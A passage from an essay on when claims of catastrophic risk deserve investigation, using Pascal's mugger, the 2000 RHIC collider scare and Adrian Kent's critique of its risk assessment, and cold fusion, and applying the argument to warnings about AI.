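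That reply depends on the word "claimed". If a high estimate is enough to get past the objection, anyone who wants attention has a reason to give one, and the mugger can say 10%. Messinger and colleagues make the problem worse by extending the rule from disasters to missed benefits. A promise of cheap, clean energy then also lowers the bar for a hearing, and every inventor of a perpetual motion machine could ask for one. For AI, this version of the rule could support arguments both for and against a pause, since someone could say that a pause would cause millions of deaths by delaying new medicines.

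A scare about a particle collider shows how to apply the rule without giving in to every alarm. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York started up in 2000, some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would swallow the Earth. A team of physicists wrote a reassuring assessment, then revised it after another physicist, Adrian Kent, found its treatment of risk badly flawed. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the revision put the risk of destroying the Earth at no worse than 1 in 50,000 on its most conservative assumptions. With six billion people then alive, a risk of that size would mean 120,000 expected deaths.

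In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent complains that the US government authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original risk assessment, and that, as far as Kent knew, nobody sought approval again after it was revised. The alarm was almost certainly false, but it deserved a better check than it first got. Physicists could also complete that check using a natural experiment, since the Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic rays hitting it at comparable energies.

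So a low bar for investigating a claim is safe if the investigation can lower the claim's probability as well as raise it. The mugger's threat doesn't meet this condition because there is nothing to examine. Cold fusion did in 1989, because physicists could look for neutrons. Warnings about AI meet it in part. There is no evidence comparable to the Moon's survival to reassure people about machines that nobody has built, but researchers can check whether a model stops when it learns that its target is a real person, and repeat the check on the next model.
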